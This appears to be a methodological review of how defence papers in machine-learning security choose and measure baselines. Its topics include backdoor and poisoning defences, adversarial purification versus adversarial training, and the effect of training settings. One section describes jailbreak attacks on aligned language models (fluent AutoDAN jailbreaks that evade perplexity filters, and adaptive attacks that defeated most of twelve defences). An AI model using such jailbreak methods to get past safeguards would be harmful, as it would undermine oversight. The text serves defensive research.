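The selection of 16 defences favours recent work and leaves out some of the field's usual baselines, including STRIP and Fine-Pruning, the second and third most popular. The experiments therefore can't show whether these two are too weak to be useful.

Ease of integration is the selection criterion most likely to distort the result without anyone noticing. A defence may be hard to install because it depends on extra models or an unusual training procedure, and these may be part of why it works. Leaving out such a defence is reasonable for a team with 16 defences to run, but less reasonable for an author when it is the main competitor to their own.

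The selection rule doesn't consider how strong a defence is. Because reported scores are unreliable, this kept the testers from favouring defences that had only faced weak attacks. But the rule produces a varied sample, and an author who claims to beat the state of the art needs to compare against the strongest defences. The rule doesn't require a common threat model either. Abad and colleagues let each defence keep its own assumptions, so they compare defences that need control of training with defences that receive a finished model.

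### How the ranking changed between datasets

Abad and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K, using four model architectures and five attacks. The attacks ranged from BadNets, which puts a fixed patch on an image, to Narcissus, which leaves the labels of the poisoned training images correct. They varied the poisoning rate, the share of training data the attacker alters, from 0.5 to 20 per cent, and also tested each defence with no attack.

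On MNIST, the defences that performed best were PDB, which plants the defender's own protective backdoor, and NAD, which retrains the model with guidance from a second network. Both kept clean accuracy between about 92 and 99 per cent and limited attack success to roughly 10 to 18 per cent. The table gives average results for five defences on the larger datasets at a 5 per cent poisoning rate, one of the most common in the literature.

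| Defence | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet-1K clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 62.2 | 22.0 | Did not finish | Did not finish |
| NAD | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 38.6 | 25.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| BadExpert | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| MetaSift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |

On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD are the two best baselines, and an author would have reason to leave out MetaSift, which searches the training data for a clean subset. On ImageNet-1K, however, MetaSift is the only one of the 13 defences that works. NAD leaves the model unusable, and PDB did not finish within the ten-hour limit. A paper that tests only on small images could therefore beat PDB and NAD without showing that it improves on the best available defence for large images.

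Ranking defences by attack success alone would be misleading. I-BAU's attack success on ImageNet-1K is only 4.4 per cent, but the repaired model classifies fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary images correctly. NAD's attack success is 50.0 per cent, and its accuracy is 0.1 per cent, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Its average attack success is also exactly 50.0 per cent when the model has no backdoor. The broken model probably gives every image the same class, so the attack scores 100 per cent if that is the attacker's target class and zero otherwise, regardless of any backdoor.

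Papers on defences often omit clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues found attack success reported for about 65 per cent of the defences at AI conferences and 80 per cent of those at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only about 48 and 39 per cent. Some of the defences without it are detectors, for which detection rates are a more natural measure. Still, an author who copies an attack success rate from a paper that omits clean accuracy can't know whether the baseline defence left the model usable.

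Abad and colleagues also measured how consistent each defence is across datasets. For each combination of attack, architecture and poisoning rate, they calculated the mean attack success over the datasets, then the average distance of each dataset's figure from that mean. A defence with attack success of 10, 20 and 60 per cent on three datasets has a mean of 30 and distances of 20, 10 and 30, so it scores 20. A lower score means more consistent results, but a defence that fails with 90 per cent attack success on every dataset also scores zero. The scores closest to zero were those of I-BAU, PDB and Trap and Replace, which draws the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU has almost no clean accuracy, Trap and Replace has about 15 per cent, and PDB doesn't finish.

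It is hard to say how much of the change in ranking is due to the dataset. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its code, which they considered the only fair option, and they acknowledge that this probably understated how well several defences can perform. If a defence's developers chose those settings for small images, its collapse on ImageNet-1K may be due to the settings as much as the method. The datasets also differ in which attacks work. Without any defence, Narcissus succeeded less than 0.2 per cent of the time on MNIST and less than 2 per cent on ImageNet-1K, so there was almost nothing to defend against, but it worked well on CIFAR-100. This difference can't explain MetaSift's poor accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was only 12.6 per cent even with no attack.

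Small differences in the table are not very reliable. Undefended models with no backdoor average about 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-1K, yet BadExpert, which filters suspicious inputs, averages 77. Failed runs are missing from the results, so BadExpert's average may leave out some of the weaker architectures. Some results also vary by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, though clean accuracy was stable for most.

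The model's architecture could also change how defences rank. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced attack success to about 7 per cent on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51 per cent on a vision transformer. Most of the reviewed papers use ResNets, which are also convolutional, so their baselines' scores are a poor guide to how the same defences perform on transformers.

The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. Testing one baseline on one dataset with all four architectures, five attacks and four poisoning rates takes 80 runs. At that average, six baselines would need about 700 hours, or a month on a single machine of the same kind, and ImageNet-1K would take longer. Few authors can do this for every paper, so some copying or narrowing of the comparison is inevitable.

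### Matching defences to attacks

Comparing against many defences is of little use if they address different threats. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) covers backdoors as well as training-data poisoning that makes a model worse at everything or makes it misclassify a few chosen inputs that contain no trigger. The survey sorts around 45 attacks and more than 70 defences for computer vision, groups the defences into six families, and matches them with the attacks they are meant to prevent.

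Testing every defence against every attack would involve at least 3,150 pairs. Wu and colleagues tested all 72 pairings of 8 attacks with 9 defences in *BackdoorBench* (2022). A match on paper therefore helps in deciding which pairs to test, but it does not replace a measured score.

Cinà and colleagues also distinguish the situations in which a user can be attacked. A user may train a model from scratch on data from an untrusted source, or download a pretrained model and train only its final part. A user without enough computing power may have someone else do all the training. The attacker then controls the training, and the user can only examine the finished model, for instance by checking its accuracy on separate data. ABL would make no sense as a baseline in this last case, because the user cannot run it. A count of baselines would not distinguish papers that leave ABL out for this reason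 from papers that overlook it.

### When the missing baseline is a simple one

Counting baselines also can't show whether a different choice would have changed a paper's conclusion. That requires adding the missing baseline and running the experiment again, which Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) did in two cases in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They mostly study machine learning used for security, such as finding malware, rather than defences of machine learning models, but the problem of choosing a baseline is much the same.

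"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" describes ten common pitfalls. One is the "inappropriate baseline", an evaluation with too few baseline methods or none, so that nobody can tell whether the new method improves on existing ones. Comparing only nearly identical learning models also counts. The paper recommends adding simple models, models built by automatic tools, and methods that involve no learning.

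To find out how common the pitfalls are, Arp and colleagues picked 30 papers that rely prominently on machine learning from ten years of the same four security conferences that Abad and colleagues used. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently and then discussed it with a third, giving its authors the benefit of the doubt. Before those discussions, the reviewers' agreement was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each pitfall affected between 17 and 90 per cent of the papers at least partly. Arp and colleagues name five pitfalls that affected more than half of the papers, and inappropriate baselines aren't among them, which suggests that this pitfall affected between 17 and 50 per cent, or 5 to 15 papers.

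Arp and colleagues selected the 30 papers partly by judgement, and the sample is small, so even an exact percentage would be a rough guide to the field. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 49 of 135 responded. The questions covered whether each pitfall might affect the author's own paper, whether it was frequent and whether it was easy to avoid, so the answers don't explain why authors chose their baselines.

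To demonstrate the pitfalls, they chose systems to rerun from fields in which they had published. The results therefore show that a missing baseline can matter, but not how often it does.

One of the systems was KITSUNE, which detects attacks on a computer network. It calculates 115 features for each packet of data and feeds them to 12 small neural networks, whose outputs go to a final network that decides whether the traffic is abnormal. Arp and colleagues compared it with a boxplot, a textbook method for spotting outliers. They counted the packets in a sliding ten-second window and called the traffic malicious if the count fell outside the range

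Q1 − 1.5 × IQR to Q3 + 1.5 × IQR,

where Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the counts in normal traffic and IQR is the difference between them. Both methods had to find an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. With false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent, KITSUNE caught 88.2 per cent of the malicious packets and the boxplot caught 99.6 per cent.

The boxplot outperformed KITSUNE because the recorded attack was conspicuous. Packet frequency changed sharply when the attack began, and all normal activity seemed to stop, so a method that only counted packets could easily detect it. Arp and colleagues argue that this experiment gives no reason to accept KITSUNE's extra complexity, and that the original researchers would have seen this if they had tried a simple baseline. They don't claim that a boxplot would catch Mirai on a real network, or that KITSUNE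 can't detect other attacks.

The other system, VulDeePecker, uses a neural network that reads program code in sequence to find security flaws. Arp and colleagues compared it with a linear classifier whose input is only which short runs of symbols occur in the code, not how they are arranged. At a false-positive rate of 2.9 per cent, VulDeePecker found 81.8 per cent of the flawed snippets, while the linear classifier found 96.3 per cent with a model about 18 times smaller. An automatic tool that combines standard models found 89.4 per cent.

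Comparing only with other neural networks might never have exposed the problem. The linear model's success suggests that the order of the code hardly matters on this dataset, and an analysis of VulDeePecker's predictions supported this. VulDeePecker relied heavily on brackets, commas and placeholders for numbers, many of which stood for buffer sizes, the amounts of memory set aside for data. Some sizes appeared almost only in safe snippets. Of 116 snippets with a buffer size of 32, 115 had no flaw. A model can score well by learning such coincidences without learning what makes code unsafe.

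## How single papers choose baselines, and what diversity adds

Readers can rarely tell from the number of baselines why a paper chose them. Some papers give a reason, though, and readers can check it against the paper's own results.

*FlowPure* compares its purifier with four others and leaves out adversarial training, on the grounds that it is a separate family of defences that hardens the classifier itself. This is a good reason if the aim is to find a better way of cleaning images, but a poor one if the aim is to protect a classifier, since someone who needs protection doesn't care which family provides it.

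### What a comparison within one family isolates

The four baselines, DiffPure, ADBM, GDMP and LM, use a diffusion model to purify images in different ways. GDMP works like DiffPure but steers the cleaned image towards the original, while LM adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The new purifier has several versions, and the one meant for adaptive attackers works like DiffPure but uses a flow model, which follows a straighter path from noise to image. All five methods purify images for the same classifier, so differences in their scores should come from the purification.

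The researchers measured the baselines themselves. They used code released by the developers of DiffHammer, a strong attack on purifiers, and fine-tuned ADBM again with its original settings. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under DiffHammer, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Purifier | Clean | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.99 | 40.64 | 17.70 |
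| GDMP | 92.41 | 33.78 | 14.90 |
| LM | 82.94 | 12.55 | 4.82 |
| ADBM | 91.93 | 32.35 | 13.15 |
| New purifier | 89.60 | 43.12 | 21.87 |

These purifiers are partly random, so an attacker whose image fails can submit it again and may succeed. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right all ten times.

The new purifier, a flow model, leads DiffPure by 2.5 points on average. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points over three runs, so this gap alone is weak evidence. *FlowPure* also varies the amount of noise that each method adds, which allows a better comparison. At settings where both have a clean accuracy between 91 and 92 per cent, the flow model scores 40.4 under attack and DiffPure scores 35.3. Matching clean accuracy is easy within a family of defences like this one, because both have the same setting to adjust. However, the flow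 model also has a different network architecture, so the 5-point gap may not all come from the new idea.

Two of the baselines may be better than the table suggests. LM is one step of a larger defence, and the researchers tested only that step. ADBM scores 8 points below DiffPure here, although Li and colleagues found it 5.5 points better. The number of cleaning steps may partly explain this difference. DiffPure cleaned each image in ten steps, but the attack calculated its gradients through a five-step version. ADBM used five steps in both cases. The attack therefore matched ADBM exactly but DiffPure only roughly, which may have raised DiffPure's score. The new purifier had the same advantage as DiffPure.

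### Leading one family and losing to another

A table limited to one family can't show whether the family is worth using. In this invented example, time is relative to running the classifier alone:

| Defence | Family | Clean | Under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New purifier | Purification | 90 | 45 | 100 |
| Purifier A | Purification | 89 | 41 | 100 |
| Purifier B | Purification | 92 | 34 | 250 |
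| Model T | Adversarial training | 86 | 62 | 1 |

The new purifier is the best defence by 4 points if the last row is left out, but the defence in that row beats it by 17 points and takes a hundredth of the time.

Model T isn't better for everyone, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary images. If a share a of all inputs are attacks, overall accuracy is

(1 − a) × clean accuracy + a × accuracy under attack.

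This gives 90 − 45a for the new purifier and 86 − 24a for model T. The two are equal when a is about 0.19, so the purifier makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 19 per cent of inputs are attacks. That assumes every mistake does equal harm. If a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary error, model T is better even when attacks are rare.

The real figures are similar to the invented ones. *FlowPure* acknowledges that adversarial training remains more effective when the attacker has full access. Its best purifier keeps 43 per cent accuracy under DiffHammer, while the strongest adversarially trained model in Li and colleagues' table keeps about 71 per cent under AutoAttack. The size of the gap is uncertain because the attacks differ, but 28 points is a lot to attribute to that difference alone. Purification is also slower. The classifier alone takes 0.01 seconds for 64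 images, while the new purifier takes 1.20 seconds.

Purification doesn't always save on training, though it is meant to. One version of the new purifier learns from images altered by a slow attack. Each batch takes 5.5 seconds, so 300,000 batches take about 19 days on one graphics card. Generating the attacked images in advance would shorten this.

### Putting two families in one table

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, compare their purifier with both families. It blurs the image slightly and then restores the detail with a super-resolution model, which turns blurred pictures into sharp ones. Some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, all for the same type of classifier, are these:

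| Defence | Family | Clean | AutoAttack | Averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model | Adversarial training | 87.50 | 65.24 | 68.89 |
| DiffPure | Purification | 89.23 | 71.03 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | Purification | 84.85 | 71.18 | 68.36 |
| MimicDiffusion | Purification | 92.10 | 75.45 | 68.20 |
| New purifier | Purification | 92.54 | 82.02 | 80.86 |

Four of the five older purifiers that Dai and colleagues list for this classifier beat the best adversarially trained model under AutoAttack, but none of them does under averaged PGD. If the table included only purifiers, the new one would still lead under both attacks, but readers couldn't see that purifiers' advantage over adversarial training depends on the attack.

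Even the averaged PGD scores may be far too high. GDMP scores 68.36 here but 33.78 in the *FlowPure* table, with the same type of classifier and the same budget. The attacks differ, and GDMP's settings apparently do too, since its clean accuracy is 84.85 in one paper and 92.41 in the other. An author copying a GDMP score could choose either number and cite a source for it.

The new purifier's own score has a similar problem. Its blurring stage blocks gradients, so Dai and colleagues calculated them only through the diffusion stage, which means averaged PGD was not optimised against the whole defence. They also tried an attack that replaces gradients with approximations, and the purifier kept 81.24 per cent accuracy. But in *FlowPure*, the same sort of attack leaves DiffPure with 71.74 per cent, while DiffHammer leaves it with 40.64 per cent. The new purifier's 12-point lead over adversarial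 training could easily disappear under a stronger attack.

Dai and colleagues excluded defences that use extra data from their comparison. The rule matters because extra data can make adversarial training much stronger. Yet their own purifier uses a super-resolution model trained on ImageNet, even when it defends a CIFAR-10 classifier, so by a strict reading the rule would exclude it too. A fairer table would include defences that use extra data and label them as such.

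They made another exclusion when testing unrestricted attacks, in which the attacker generates a new image instead of altering an existing one within a budget. They compared only purifiers, because adversarial training has a different threat model. But they also write that existing defences were designed mainly for small alterations, so the same argument would exclude the older purifiers. Against one of these attacks on CIFAR-10, the older purifiers score between 22 and 27 per cent and the new one scores 34. Without a result for an adversarially trained model, readers can't tell how it would rank.

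Dai and colleagues give error ranges for their own defence but not for the baselines. The score of 51.13 they report for DiffPure with a larger classifier is identical to a figure in Li and colleagues' paper, which suggests that at least this entry was copied. Copying is more tempting when baselines come from different families of defence, because researchers would otherwise have to get several unrelated kinds of software working.

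### Two choices from 2021

Older papers often varied their baselines in other ways. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) proposed a detector based on the idea that an attacked image is usually close to the boundary between two classes, so a second attack changes its label easily. They compared it with four other detectors, two from artificial intelligence research and two from software engineering, to avoid favouring one community's methods.

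They chose one of the four because a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner, subtitled "Bypassing Ten Detection Methods", had found it the most effective of ten detectors on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner had nevertheless bypassed all ten.

Zhao and colleagues ran each baseline with its original code and parameters, and tested their own detector on the models and attacks that came with that code. This gave the baselines every chance to do well, but the best single version of the new detector still beat them in 19 of 21 tests. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. No test included more than two of the four baselines, so the results can't be used to rank all four.

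In these tests the attacker did not know about the detector. Zhao and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only on their own method, since such attacks have to be designed separately for each defence. The adaptive results therefore have no baseline. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time against an adversarially trained model and never when they added their detector. Another detector might have done the same, but to find out they would have had to add each baseline detector to the same model and attack it too.

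In *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) divided defences into adversarial training, preprocessing and detection, and then built a defence that combines the last two. A detector checks for unusual image statistics, and only the images it flags go through a denoiser. They argue that denoising every image can blur clean ones and make the classifier less accurate.

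A hybrid like this, which denoises only the images its detector flags, needs both detection and denoising baselines, plus separate tests of its own parts. Running the same denoiser on every image would show whether the detector protects clean accuracy. Rejecting every flagged image would show what the denoiser adds. Baselines from other papers can't isolate either effect, because they differ from the hybrid in too many ways.

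### Why similar baselines count for less

Suppose a new defence is no better than the existing ones, so it has an even chance of beating any given baseline. If four baselines succeed and fail independently, it beats all four with probability 1/16. If they share one weakness, and so succeed or fail together depending on whether the attack exploits it, the new defence beats all four with probability 1/2. Beating all four is therefore fairly strong evidence of an improvement if the baselines are independent, but almost none if they share a weakness.

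Statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. Treat the new defence's lead over each of k baselines as its general improvement plus an error due to that baseline's particular weaknesses. If the errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, the average lead is as reliable as one from

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent baselines. With eight baselines and a correlation of 0.1, that is 4.7. With a correlation of 0.8 it is only 1.2. More baselines of the same kind don't help much, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, even a hundred baselines are worth less than two independent ones.

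In research on adversarial patches, the overlap follows from the definitions. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies these attacks, in which the attacker can change a small region of an image completely, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. A certified detector guarantees a warning for every harmful patched version of the images it certifies.

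Nearly all these detectors make many copies of an image, each with a different region masked, so that any possible patch is hidden in at least one copy. Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean image correctly. If an attacker then adds a patch that changes the image's label, the copy that hides the patch still gets the correct label. The two labels disagree, so the detector issues a warning.

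Zhou and colleagues set out the rules of the existing detectors side by side:

- The basic rule certifies an image if all its masked copies get the true label.
- PatchGuard++ also requires the classifier's confidence in every copy to be above a threshold.
- ViP and PatchCensor require all the copies to get the same label as the unmasked image, whether or not it is correct.

For an image that the classifier labels correctly, ViP and PatchCensor use the same rule as the basic detector. With the same classifier and masks, these three detectors must certify exactly the same correctly labelled images, and PatchGuard++ can certify only some of them. A comparison with all four is therefore narrower than it looks, because any other differences in certified accuracy would come from the classifiers or masks.

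HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues propose, drops the shared requirement and can certify an image even when some masked copies get the wrong label, as long as the classifier has low confidence in those labels. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2 per cent of the image, ViP's certified accuracy is 9.1 points below its clean accuracy, and HiCert reduces this gap to 0.1. However, HiCert issues more warnings, because it also flags images with low-confidence copies. Zhou and colleagues accept this for safety-critical uses, and they point out that a trivial detector could certify every image by always issuing a warning. Comparisons of certified accuracy therefore need to report false alarms as well.

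### Measuring a shared weakness

For most defences, researchers have to measure how much the weaknesses overlap. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether images altered to defeat one defence also defeat others in the same family. The attacker had full access to one defence but could neither inspect nor query the others. The researchers then tested the other defences on the same images and counted the errors.

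The eight target purifiers were two simple filters, JPEG compression, and five diffusion methods, including DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. Under a rule like the backdoor review's, which requires a defence from each major category, these might count as three kinds of defence. All eight protected the same undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet-style photographs. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

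Images altered against the classifier alone fooled it every time, but fooled the purified versions only 16 per cent of the time on average. By the usual static test, then, these are useful defences. Images altered against one fast diffusion purifier fooled the other eight far more often:

| Purifier | Altered against the classifier | Altered against another purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 |
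| Gaussian filter | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The last column averages 79.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4 per cent, which also includes the classifier with no purifier. At 8/255, every purifier failed at least 97 per cent of the time.

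The attack did not cause all of these errors. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system classified correctly beforehand, but in their table the purifiers' clean accuracy averages about 93 per cent. About 7 of the 79.5 points could therefore be ordinary mistakes, which still leaves most of the effect.

The shared classifier might also explain part of it, since the altered images fooled the unprotected ResNet-50 87.6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that a shared classifier isn't enough. Images altered to fool the mean filter instead fooled DiffPure only 7.4 per cent of the time, and DiffPure makes nearly 5 per cent errors even on clean images. This is convincing evidence that the purifier matters, though the purifiers might have less weakness in common if each protected a different classifier. Most purification papers, including *FlowPure*, use the same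 classifier behind every purifier. This helps isolate the purifier's effect but makes the baselines more likely to fail together.

The mean filter result also shows that an attack that gets past a diffusion purifier usually gets past a filter too, but an attack on a filter reveals little about diffusion purifiers. So once a table includes a strong diffusion purifier, simple filters add little evidence of robustness, though they still help show whether the purifier's extra computation is worthwhile.

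Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. Wang and colleagues tested four of these classifiers with different architectures, and images altered to fool one fooled another only 5.8 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 1.4 to 13.6. These models are hard to fool even directly, so it is fairer to divide each figure by the success rate of an attack aimed at the target itself, which gives between about 10 and 32 per cent. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", fits the purifiers but overstates how much adversarially trained models share weaknesses at this budget. Four adversarially trained baselines with different architectures are probably closer to four independent tests than four purifiers are.

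Baselines can share most of their weaknesses even when attack success rates are low. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared adversarially trained image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for a language model to use. Images altered to attack an encoder called FARE also caused errors with another, SimCLIP, 11.6 per cent of the time. Attacking SimCLIP directly caused errors only 12.8 per cent of the time, so the two encoders have almost the same weaknesses. A third encoder, TeCoA, shared only about half of its weaknesses with either and would make a more informative second baseline.

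Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between defence families. It is reasonable to expect less transfer between a purifier and an adversarially trained model than between two purifiers, but their results don't establish this.

*FlowPure* concentrates on attackers who know the classifier but don't know that a purifier protects it, and it leaves out a comparison with adversarial training. A fair comparison is difficult because adversarial training has no separate component to hide. One solution is to let the attacker see only an ordinary classifier in both cases. Wang and colleagues did this in a side experiment at 4/255, and the altered images fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 33 per cent for the purifiers. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two tests differed in attack length and in how they treated clean errors. But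 adversarial training looks like a serious rival even in the setting that should suit purifiers best.

### A common baseline set for language models

Language model researchers had a varied set of baselines early on. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues adapted three ideas from work on images to jailbreaks:

- Detection uses a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable.
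- Preprocessing rewrites the request in other words or splits its words into different pieces before the model reads them.
- Adversarial training teaches the model with examples of attacks.

The baselines that Jain and colleagues chose cover several families of defence and, apart from adversarial training, take little compute to run. The perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, worked well at first because the automated attacks of the time added near-gibberish to requests. Jain and colleagues found that attackers struggled to adapt because searching for effective text is slow and difficult. They left open whether better search methods would change this.

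The perplexity filter lost much of its value later in 2023, when Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN attack produced fluent jailbreaks that could pass such filters. Beating a perplexity filter on fluent attacks therefore shows very little about a new defence, because the filter is not suited to them. Newer defences are not automatically better baselines either, since adaptive attacks defeated most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

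## Controlled reruns: how training and tuning change a baseline

How strong a baseline is depends on how the defence was trained as well as on which defence it is. Two teams can train the same defence on the same images, attack it in the same way and get results several points apart because they choose different settings, such as the length of training. In a controlled rerun, researchers retrain or retest several defences under common conditions to show how much of a published gain came from the method and how much from the settings.

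### When to stop training

Plain adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues described in 2017, uses PGD to generate the attacked training images. Many later papers claimed to improve on it. The best known is TRADES (2019), which also penalises the model for giving different predictions on an image and its attacked version. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6 per cent.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the plain method could do just as well if they stopped training sooner. Developers usually train ordinary classifiers for as long as they can because accuracy on new images rarely suffers, but in adversarial training it does. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8 per cent about halfway through training, just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step). It then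 fell to 48.6 per cent by the end, even though the model kept improving on its training images. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent.

Rice and colleagues also used the architecture and 20-step PGD attack from the TRADES evaluation. In that setting, the plain method scored 57.7 at its best point in training, about a point above the 56.6 reported for TRADES. When they trained TRADES with its public code, it peaked at 55.9 and ended at 49.4, so TRADES also depends on early stopping, which its developers had used. A paper that compared TRADES at its peak with a plain model at the end of training would show a lead of about 8 points (56.6 against 48.6), almost all of it due to the difference in stopping time.

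Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over the plain method. The exception in their experiments was extra data. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, raised the best robust accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

These peaks give the model an unfair advantage because they were picked using the test images. To measure that advantage, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. The smaller network then scored 53.1 on the test images instead of 53.3, so the advantage was very small.

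### Weight decay and other overlooked settings

Early stopping could not be the whole explanation. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that TRADES's own code stops training one epoch (one pass through the training images) after the learning rate drops. Rice and colleagues had therefore compared two methods that both stopped early, and the older one still came out slightly ahead.

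Pang and colleagues found three other differences in the code. The most important was weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at each training step to keep it from fitting the training images too closely. TRADES used 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. The two recipes also started the training attack from different kinds of random noise and differed in how they handled batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, during that attack. Pang and colleagues found that recipes this similar could differ by about 5 points of robust accuracy.

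They then listed the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images, and only two of the methods stopped training early. Authors generally take care to compare models with the same architecture but pay much less attention to matching these settings.

To measure what the settings are worth, Pang and colleagues began with plain adversarial training and changed one thing at a time. They used CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and no extra data, and tested every model with ten-step PGD and most with AutoAttack as well. These are some of the results for a Wide ResNet, a common architecture in this field:

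| Change to the default recipe | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Weight decay of 0.0001 instead of 0.0005 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Batches of 512 images instead of 128 | 50.17 | Not given |
| Adam optimiser instead of SGD | 52.54 | 46.52 |
| Training attack stopped early | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| Different batch normalisation mode | 56.04 | 51.93 |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 56.31 | 51.96 |
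| Labels softened slightly | 57.31 | 53.00 |

The lower weight decay reduces accuracy by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. That is more than the gain many papers claim for a new method, yet it barely shows in clean accuracy, which moves only from 86.07 to 85.87. A lower weight decay also makes the model overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues tried cutting the learning rate much earlier for those models, but they were still less robust.

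Some settings have to change together. Using batches of 512 images lowers the score under PGD by 6.4 points, but raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size reverses most of that drop and brings the score to 55.49. A team that reruns someone else's defence with larger batches, perhaps to make better use of its hardware, could weaken it badly without noticing if it leaves the learning rate unchanged.

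Stopping the training attack early is a different trick from stopping training early. The attack on each training image normally runs for a fixed number of steps. A 2020 method called friendly adversarial training stops it soon after the image fools the model, so the model learns from easier examples. In one version, labelled 40/100, the attack may run one step further from epoch 40 and another step further from epoch 100. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the results were:

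| Training attack | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Stopped early (40/100) | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |

The trick adds 4 points of clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by only 0.4 points under PGD, but by 2.5 under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks grows from 5.1 points to 7.2, so a team that tuned its settings by PGD score would choose the trick partly because PGD overestimates the resulting model's robustness. A retrained baseline therefore still needs a strong attack, during tuning as well as in the final test.

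The smallest differences in these tables could be due to chance. When Pang and colleagues trained one TRADES model five times at each of two slightly different budgets, AutoAttack accuracy had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24 points. They also warn that the best settings may not work best on other datasets.

### TRADES with a different weight decay

Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES. Combining their results for the two methods explains what Rice and colleagues had seen. All four models below are Wide ResNets of the same size, and the figures are AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

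| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 |
| 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 |

TRADES leads by about 2 points in either row. But Rice and colleagues trained the plain method with a weight decay of 0.0005 and TRADES with 0.0002, the value in its released code. That amounts to comparing 52.19 for the plain method with 50.94 for TRADES, which puts the plain method ahead by more than a point.

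Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar result in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained both methods with the same settings and chose the stopping point on separate validation images. Plain adversarial training averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and TRADES scored 51.91%. With extra unlabelled images, the scores were 58.41% and 59.45%. Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two TRADES runs, which may have raised its score slightly, but with such a small standard deviation the advantage is only about a tenth of a point. TRADES seems to give a real but modest improvement in robustness, though it also lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

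The higher weight decay was enough to put TRADES, a 2019 method, back at the top of the public AutoAttack ranking at 8/255 for models trained without extra data. The larger of Pang and colleagues' retrained TRADES models scored 54.39, compared with 53.74 for the best existing entry. They say the change added about 4 points, but the gains in their tables range from 2.0 to 3.8.

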